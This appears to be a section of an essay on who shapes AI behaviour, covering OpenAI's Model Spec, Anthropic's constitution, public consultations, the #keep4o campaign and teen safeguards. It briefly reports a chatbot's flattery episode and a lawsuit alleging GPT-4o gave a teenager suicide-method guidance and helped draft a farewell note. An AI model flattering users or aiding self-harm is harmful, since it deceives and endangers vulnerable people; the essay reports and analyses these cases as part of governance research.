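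On 29 October 2026 OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec, announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The new version was organised around five values (faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care) and dropped much of the detailed advice on style. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI said that it writes the document and sets the boundaries, developers who build on its models direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both.

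Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its document a constitution. The current version dates from January 2026. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists five people as authors, all at Anthropic, along with "several Claude models" and many other contributors.

The constitution directly affects preference training because Anthropic uses Claude to produce training material from it, including rankings of possible answers. In that part of the training, an AI model compares answers by applying what the constitution's writers wrote, which replaces the judgments of raters. What 60 people out of 100 would have chosen therefore never enters the calculation.

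Anthropic also asked outsiders and earlier Claude models to comment on Claude's constitution. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, counted fifteen named external contributors, two of them Catholic clergy. Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026) reports that two other contributors, the law professor Jonathan Zittrain and the lecturer Jordi Weinstock, spoke at Harvard in September. Zittrain credited Anthropic with being open that its document is not a constitution in the lawyers' sense of "constitutive and flowing from the governed". The company chose these reviewers for their expertise and kept the final decision. One critic complained in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that Anthropic hadn't explained who is in charge of changing the document or who must approve a change.

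These two companies are more open than most. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, found no detailed specification for the models of Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. People who disagree with how one of those models behaves may be unable to tell whether the developer intended that behaviour.

Even a published document only describes how a model is meant to behave. OpenAI acknowledged that its current models don't fully reflect the October version, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. At the Harvard event, Neerav Kingsland of Anthropic said he wouldn't claim that Claude follows its constitution "100 percent of the time". Even if the public wrote every word of such a document, other parts of the model's training would still shape some of its behaviour.

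### Asking a sample of the public

In 2023, Anthropic tried letting the public write the document. It worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that looks for ways to give people more control over technology. A survey company selected about 1,000 Americans to match the country's population on age, income and other characteristics. The participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. Letting them add statements came closer than most consultations to Dahl's fourth condition, that anyone who prefers a missing alternative can put it on the ballot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes how the researchers turned the votes into a public constitution and trained a model on it.

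Polis sorts participants into groups of people who vote alike, and the researchers scored each statement by multiplying together the shares of each group that agreed with it. Suppose one group has 800 members and the other has 200. A statement with 90 percent agreement in the large group and 30 percent in the small one scores 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. A statement with 60 percent agreement in both scores 0.36 and ranks higher, even though only 60 percent of all participants agree with it and 78 percent agree with the first. The rule protects a minority against a majority that doesn't share its views. It doesn't reflect how strongly either group feels, which is the objection Dahl made to the Senate.

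About half of the ideas in the public constitution also appeared in the one Anthropic's staff had written. The public version emphasized objectivity and the needs of people with disabilities more. Anthropic then trained two small models that differed only in which constitution they used. The model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias on a standard test and did about as well as the other at language and mathematics.

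The experiment showed that ordinary people could write a workable behaviour document, but it had little effect on the product. Anthropic continued to write Claude's constitution itself. In 2024 it reported adding one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the version it used for Claude 3 models.

OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* reports that the company's pilot studies with about 1,000 people informed some of the changes in the February 2025 version. OpenAI published a larger account that August, *Collective alignment*, for which it recruited roughly 1,000 people in 19 countries, all able to read English and about a third living in the United States. Each person ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 requests and explained the rankings, but did not vote on rules.

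The researchers then had an AI model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. Its rankings agreed with the participants' about 80 percent of the time. They differed most over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

Eighty percent is higher than the congruence that Lax and Phillips found between state policies and majorities, but the two figures don't measure the same thing. OpenAI chose the requests and generated the answers, so participants could rank only what it gave them. Bachrach and Baratz would have asked which questions were left out. OpenAI pointed out that the AI model that applied the Spec had itself learned from human preferences, so its interpretation of the text may have reflected the public's views. As with the mayor and her council, agreement alone can't show influence, since OpenAI might have written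 the same document without asking anyone.

Disagreements between the company and participants are better evidence of who decides. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a news summary, OpenAI adopted a clarification that its models may write political content for a broad or unspecified audience. Many participants also wanted the models to tailor political content to particular people, but the company refused because of the risk of large-scale targeting. It also put off deciding whether to allow erotica for consenting adults, a change participants supported.

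OpenAI has a reasonable argument for the refusal. Participants judged one request at a time, and someone who sees nothing wrong with a single tailored leaflet may be appalled by ten million of them. This argument could have changed participants' minds, but the company didn't go back to them with it or with the wording of its final proposals, and it listed this omission among the work's limitations. OpenAI made the decisions through internal review. Dahl had wanted randomly chosen citizens to spend a year on a single issue, while the participants each spent far less time, spread over many issues.

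OpenAI also said that the more authority a rule had, the less likely public input was to change it. A majority of participants therefore had the best chance of changing the defaults, which users can often change themselves, and the worst chance of changing the hard rules, which nobody can override. OpenAI's reason is that the hard rules guard against catastrophic or illegal uses. That may justify the arrangement, but it gives the public the least influence over the rules for which it matters most who decides.

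### Invited groups and open calls

More recent consultations have relied less on samples of the public. In 2026, Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* described talks with scholars, clergy and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. The company said it hoped the talks "might inform" the constitution and the rest of its training, but didn't commit to using them. Prompted by scholars' discussion of how a mentor can act as an outside conscience, Anthropic experimented with giving Claude a tool that returns a reminder of its ethical commitments in the middle of a task. Misbehaviour fell markedly in several tests, though Anthropic hadn't yet established whether the reminder or the pause caused the drop.

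Such guests may well improve the model, but their views are weak evidence of what most people want, because Anthropic chose whom to invite and the groups' leaders may not share their members' views.

Microsoft took a different approach in September 2026, when it published a draft of its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for six weeks of public comment before using it to train anything. The company had already consulted experts and business leaders and held focus groups with members of the public, according to ITPro's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*. It planned to publish a revised version towards the end of the year and to use it from 2027. In a Reuters interview carried by The Indian Express' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control*, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, said the open questions included how a model should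 interact with someone in a sensitive state.

An open call lets anyone object to a rule before it takes effect, which the 2025 participants couldn't do. But as with the thumbs-up button, people choose whether to respond. Those who care a great deal, or whose employer pays them to respond, will send in comments, and people with mild views mostly won't. Microsoft can consider the arguments in the comments without counting them as votes, but then its staff, who already decide what goes into the final code, also decide which arguments are good.

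Anthropic (2026) reported a much larger survey, though it asked about AI in general and not about how Claude should behave. The polling company YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in late 2025 and weighted the results to match the population. Seventy-one percent thought the government should be involved in developing and regulating AI. Only 15 percent trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey. Independent experts were the most trusted, at 43 percent, so Anthropic's choice of outside reviewers has more public support than its practice of keeping the final decision for itself.

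## Small groups that have changed AI behaviour

Public complaints have sometimes changed an AI company's plans much faster than any consultation. In August 2025, users who wanted to keep GPT-4o, the model behind that April's flattery episode, got OpenAI to reverse its decision to remove it within about a day. Six months later, they failed to keep it despite thousands of signatures and OpenAI's earlier promises.

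### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

Wu (2026) calculates in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days after its release in May 2024. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 as the new default and removed the older models from ChatGPT. Willison (2025) pointed out in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that users got no notice. One of OpenAI's aims was to replace a confusing menu of models with software that picked a suitable one for each request.

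Complaints soon filled the ChatGPT forum on Reddit and a question-and-answer session that OpenAI held there about the GPT-5 launch. Some users had built their work around GPT-4o, and others thought of it as a companion. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a post with 10,000 upvotes in which a user said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression.

On 8 August Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on Reddit that the company would bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers and "watch usage" to decide how long to keep it. By 12 August all paying users could select it, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever removed it again. Free users still had only GPT-5, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's Sam Altman brings back GPT-4o and boosts GPT-5 limits*.

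The protest almost certainly caused the reversal. Altman's Reddit message began by telling users the company had heard them. Engadget's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back online after users melt down* quotes him admitting that OpenAI "underestimated" how much the things people liked in GPT-4o mattered to them. OpenAI (2026) later said it had acted on clear feedback from "a subset of Plus and Pro users". Pro is its most expensive plan for individuals.

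That subset was probably very small. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) collected 1,482 English-language posts that used the hashtag #keep4o on X between 6 and 14 August. They came from only 381 accounts. About 27 percent expressed an emotional attachment to the model, and about 13 percent described relying on it for work or other practical tasks. Wu followed the hashtag until the end of March 2026 and counted 61,846 original posts from 6,270 accounts, almost ten posts each. ChatGPT had around 700 million weekly users in August 2025, or about 110,000 for every account Wu counted. These counts exclude people who protested elsewhere, but even a group ten times as large would have been a far smaller share of ChatGPT's users than the shoemakers were of their country.

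The campaigners had an advantage over the shoemakers, whose demands meant that other people would pay more for shoes. Other users had little reason to object to the campaign, because anyone who liked GPT-5 could go on using it and OpenAI bore the cost of running an older model.

OpenAI also said that the feedback "directly shaped" the models that followed, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, leading to improvements in their personality and creative help, and to settings that let users choose a style such as "Friendly" or adjust the model's warmth. OpenAI had a motive to appear attentive, because the same announcement told these users that it was retiring GPT-4o. But Engadget had reported in August, months before either new model came out, that OpenAI planned to make GPT-5 "warmer". If OpenAI's account is right, this was a bigger success for the campaign than the restoration, because it affected people who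 had never paid for ChatGPT or heard of the hashtag.

### What 0.1 percent measures

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that the newer models had the improvements people had asked for, and that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

That figure doesn't show how many people preferred GPT-4o, because free users couldn't choose it. APH Networks' *OpenAI Kills GPT-4o, the Model That Praised Everyone to a Fault* reproduces a PC Mag report that makes the same point. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 of every 1,000 users pay, and that one of those 50 picks GPT-4o on a given day. That is 0.1 percent of all users but 2 percent of those who had the choice. If free users had the same tastes, 20 of the 1,000 would have picked it, although people who pay for a chatbot may well differ from those who don't.

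Paying users may also stay with the default even when they would prefer another model. Before GPT-5, ChatGPT's menu included reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. According to figures from Altman that Willison (2025) reposted, 7 percent of Plus users used one on a given day. The share rose to 24 percent after the launch of GPT-5, whose software could select a reasoning model for them. Many people had evidently never changed the setting, so their use of the default model was weak evidence of which they would have preferred after trying both.

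Press estimates of how many people 0.1 percent represents also conflict. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, applied the percentage to an estimated 100 million daily users and got about 100,000 people. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* says the number could be hundreds of thousands. OpenAI didn't say what user total the percentage was based on. If it was the previous August's figure of 700 million weekly users, 0.1 percent would be 700,000 people.

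How much pressure these users could exert depends partly on which estimate is right. A Plus subscription cost $20 a month, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*. If everyone who chose GPT-4o had that plan and cancelled it, OpenAI would lose $2 million a month on the lower estimate and $14 million on the higher one.

A fairer test would give both models to a random sample of all users, including free users, for a few weeks, with neither model as the default. Even that could repeat the problem of the April update, since people may enjoy a warm model each day and still be worse off for relying on it.

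### The defeat in February and after

The January announcement set off a larger protest than the one in August. Wu's count of daily posts peaked around the day of the retirement. More than 20,000 people signed petitions, and when Altman appeared on a live podcast, its host said thousands of messages about GPT-4o were arriving in the chat. OpenAI retired the model on schedule.

Users had 15 days' notice, which many did not consider the "plenty" they had been promised. The Decoder reports that Altman had also promised in October to keep GPT-4o available to paying adults. Neither promise gave users a way to stop the model's retirement. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) accused the company of breaking several public promises.

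OpenAI had more reason to refuse by then. It could offer newer models with adjustable warmth and point to GPT-4o's low usage, though its own rules had helped to keep usage low. According to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by The Decoder, OpenAI officials had also said in internal meetings that they found it hard to contain GPT-4o's potential for harm and preferred to move users to safer models, a reason the company's announcement left out. In early February a California judge had consolidated 13 lawsuits involving ChatGPT users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide, had breakdowns or, in at least one case, killed someone else. Concern about harm can't fully explain the refusal, because reports of psychotic episodes among users had also preceded the first attempt to remove the model, and the protest succeeded that time.

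The campaigners' later demands were more modest and also failed. *下架 8 个月，GPT-4o 的拯救行动居然还在继续*, an October 2026 article on the Chinese technology site ITHome, reports that in February a new petition asked OpenAI to release GPT-4o's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that volunteers could preserve and study it. By October it had 472 signatures, compared with 23,930 for an older petition to keep the model in ChatGPT. On 28 February just over thirty people held a vigil outside OpenAI's San Francisco offices and brought hundreds of paper cranes. In July a coalition led by an Austrian digital-rights group called for OpenAI to release the weights or, failing that, publicly promise not to delete them. According to ITHome, OpenAI hadn't replied.

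Many of the campaigners wanted more than access to a model. Of the posts in Wu's sample that made a specific demand, 46 percent called on the company to explain or take responsibility for its decisions, and 42 percent asked it to keep or restore GPT-4o. Wu used GPT-4o mini, a smaller model from the same family, to sort the posts and has not finished checking how reliably it did so. The August protest had brought the model back, but it gave users no say in the company's next decision.

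### Safeguards for teenagers

Parents were meanwhile pressing OpenAI for more restrictions. In August 2025 the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April, sued the company. According to DIGIT, the family alleges that he exchanged up to 650 messages a day with GPT-4o, and that it gave him guidance on suicide methods and helped him draft a farewell note. They asked the court to order OpenAI to verify users' ages and refuse questions about self-harm methods.

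OpenAI changed several of its rules over the following months. On 2 September it said that ChatGPT would send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. On 16 September it said it was building a system to predict whether a user was under 18, and Altman (2025) explained in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* that the company was putting teenagers' safety first when those three principles conflicted. It introduced parental controls on 29 September. In December it added principles for users aged 13 to 17 to its Model Spec. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) describes these principles as "informed by expert guidance".

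The influence of professional and advocacy groups is partly documented. OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* (2025) says the company had spent two weeks expanding its conversations with "experts, advocacy groups and policymakers". SQ Magazine names the American Psychological Association among those who gave feedback on the December principles. This is good evidence that OpenAI heard from such groups while it was writing the rules. It doesn't show which sentences they changed, or whether OpenAI would have written much the same text without them.

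The main evidence that the Raine family influenced the new rules is that they came soon after the lawsuit and resembled what the family had asked for. But OpenAI was under other pressure at the same time. On 11 September the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, ordered OpenAI and six other companies to hand over information about chatbots and children. Adam's father testified to a Senate subcommittee on 16 September, the day of Altman's post. The political pressure was itself partly a result of the parents' campaign, so these explanations overlap. The lawsuit very likely made some difference, but how much is unknown.

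The new safeguards put the parents' demands in conflict with those of users who loved GPT-4o. In late September, users noticed that emotional conversations were switching to another model even when they had selected GPT-4o. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that this was deliberate. In Wu's sample, about a fifth of the posts with a specific demand opposed such interventions. OpenAI kept the practice anyway. NYU Stern's *Friend or Tool?* discusses the Raine case alongside the backlash over GPT-5's colder tone. The company was under pressure to make its chatbot both warmer and more careful.

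Here the case comes closest to Dahl's picture of minorities frustrating one another's ambitions, but the two groups never bargained. Legislators representing the parents and the GPT-4o users might have traded votes, but OpenAI heard each group separately and decided for both. Age prediction lets the company partly satisfy each group by setting tighter rules for teenagers and giving adults more freedom. Adults whom the system mistakes for teenagers get the tighter rules too, and it is unclear who spoke for them.

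### Demands with no proven effect

A change that follows a group's demand might have happened anyway. Crediting the group requires some evidence that the demand reached the people who made the decision and changed what they did, such as their own statement or a draft that changed after a meeting. The August restoration easily meets this test, but several other episodes do not.

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Meta for defamation after its AI falsely accused him of taking part in the 2021 attack on the US Capitol. When Meta settled in August 2025, it agreed that he would advise the company on removing political bias from its AI tools, Platformer reports. The settlement gave one person a hearing, in Dahl's sense, on how a widely used model treats politics, but it isn't evidence that Meta changed any rule on his advice.

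Governments can put pressure on AI companies as customers as well as through the law. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two standards, which the order called truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. This gave companies that want federal contracts a reason to comply. But in the February 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI had already instructed its models to be objective and have no agenda of their own. Comparing only the order and the current Model Spec could therefore give the false impression that the government had dictated the rule.

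On 2 August 2025 about 200 enthusiasts gathered in a San Francisco warehouse to hold a funeral for Claude 3, a family of models that Anthropic had begun to withdraw. Later that year Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its retired models, according to *Save GPT-4o* (2026), a petition that cited the promise as an example for OpenAI to follow. The mourners may have influenced Anthropic, but the order of events is equally consistent with the company acting for its own reasons.

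All the clearest cases involve public pressure, and most concern one company. A large business customer that wants a model to refuse fewer requests can ask its account manager privately. Groups that campaign in public therefore probably have less influence than the known cases suggest.

### How far an AI company resembles a polyarchy

Dahl thought elections made leaders pay attention to many minorities. OpenAI's users can't vote its executives out. Its leaders have to worry about customers, investors, employees, courts and governments, and any of these may care about a small group's complaint. But a group that none of them cares about has no equivalent of a rival party seeking its votes, and a company may even save money by neglecting 100,000 free users.

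The owner can also refuse every group. OpenAI restored GPT-4o and then retired it at its own discretion, and no procedure required it to count anyone's preferences. Elected governments also break promises and reject demands, but voters who feel betrayed can join other voters to replace the government, and the new one takes over the same powers. The GPT-4o campaigners could only cancel their subscriptions, which left OpenAI in full control of the model they wanted.

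An AI company might be more responsive than a polyarchy mainly because users can leave more easily than citizens can. Users can change chatbots in minutes, while a citizen may have to emigrate to escape a tariff. Lai and Wu both use the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between "exit", when dissatisfied people leave an organisation, and "voice", when they stay and complain. Lai notes that earlier studies of online platforms found collective protest more likely when leaving is hard and users have few effective ways to be heard.

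That describes the GPT-4o users well. A shop's customers can usually buy something similar elsewhere, but no competitor could offer GPT-4o, because OpenAI kept its weights private. In Wu's sample, 28 percent of the posts that gave a reason for keeping the model said there was no adequate substitute. Only about 2 percent of all the posts Wu could classify were mainly about alternatives. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that some users tried to build their own versions by training other models on GPT-4o's answers. The threat to leave was least useful to the people who cared most about the model, because leaving meant losing it.

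Some people affected by a model never use it. Starbuck's complaint was about what Meta's AI told other people. The person killed in one of the consolidated cases had no subscription, and most parents of teenage users have none to cancel. In an election, adults like these could vote alongside the users. To influence an AI company, they have to rely on courts, newspapers and legislators, which may explain why people seeking safeguards for teenagers used lawsuits and hearings, while the GPT-4o users used hashtags.

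Dahl also held that groups bargain within limits set by wider agreement, and something similar may be true here. If OpenAI had pleased GPT-4o's admirers by making it the only model for everyone, it would presumably have faced a much bigger revolt. The campaigners never asked for that, so their success in August doesn't show what the silent majority would tolerate. The April flattery episode is better evidence of a limit, since OpenAI withdrew that update within days of widespread ridicule. But the people who posted mocking screenshots were also a vocal minority, and OpenAI may have been reacting to them instead of to the majority.

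The comparison is weakest on political equality. Citizens of a polyarchy may have very unequal influence, but each starts with one vote, whereas OpenAI restored GPT-4o only for paying users.

### Many minorities, one minority or the customers

These events are consistent with at least three accounts of who governs AI behaviour.

On the first account, many minorities change how AI behaves. Subscribers won back a model, parents and child-safety advocates saw stronger protections for teenagers, and psychologists commented on the rules. The subscribers who won in August lost in September over the switching of conversations. This looks much like Dahl's government by minorities. But Dahl was describing leaders who have to take many groups into account, and a few successes don't show that OpenAI had to. They are also far too little evidence to test whether winners rotate.

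The second account is that one minority, the few people who run the developer, governs and listens selectively. They choose which experts to consult, accept demands that suit their plans and ignore others without explanation. OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o and its silence about the model's weights fit this account well. The August restoration fits it less well, because OpenAI publicly reversed a decision it had just made to remove the model. However, a dictator may also make concessions to a crowd and remain a dictator. The account would be less plausible if outsiders repeatedly forced the company to make important decisions that it firmly opposed.

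On the third account, customers govern because their spending acts as a vote. Ticong (2025), in *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*, linked the August reversal to lost subscribers. Paying users also kept GPT-4o longer than free users. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says that Business, Enterprise and Edu customers could use it in customised chatbots until 3 April 2026, seven weeks after individuals lost it. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) reports that developers who pay to build GPT-4o into their own software will lose access in January 2027.

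Part of this order has innocent explanations. A business may need more time to move its software to a new model than a person needs to get used to one. Spending also explains the teenage safeguards poorly, unless it includes the money OpenAI could lose in court or through regulation. But if every cost counts as a customer's vote, the account can explain any decision, which makes it much less useful.

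Use may matter as much as spending. The Decoder cites a New York Times report that daily and weekly return rates had become decisive measures of ChatGPT's success under Turley. Free users who return every day count by that measure, so this version of the account favours the rich less. The measure also rewards making a model hard to give up, whether or not people are glad they use it.

Better records could distinguish between these accounts. The table shows what each would lead one to expect.

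| Record | If many minorities govern | If the developer governs | If customers govern |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every outside request and its outcome, including refusals | Different groups win, sometimes against the company's wishes | Groups win mainly when they ask for what executives already wanted | Groups win in proportion to the revenue at stake |
| Drafts of rules before and after consultation | The text moves towards what the groups asked for | The text hardly changes, or changes only on minor points | The text moves towards what large customers asked for |
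| Cancellations and forecasts of lost revenue | Some groups win although little money is at stake | Decisions often go against the forecasts | Decisions follow the forecasts |

Researchers would need the full list of requests, because a company that published only the ones it granted would appear to listen to everybody. They would also need to know when executives made each decision. If OpenAI had approved parental controls before the Raine family sued, for example, the lawsuit could have affected their timing or design but not the original decision.

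OpenAI holds most of these records and has little incentive to publish them. The consolidated lawsuits may reveal some, because American courts can require a company to hand over internal messages to the other side. Those messages would mostly concern safety, and researchers would learn less from them about why the company restored GPT-4o for subscribers or ignored the request for its weights. Researchers would also have to survey a random sample of users and non-users, most of whom have probably never heard of the campaign, to find out whether any of these decisions matched what most people wanted.
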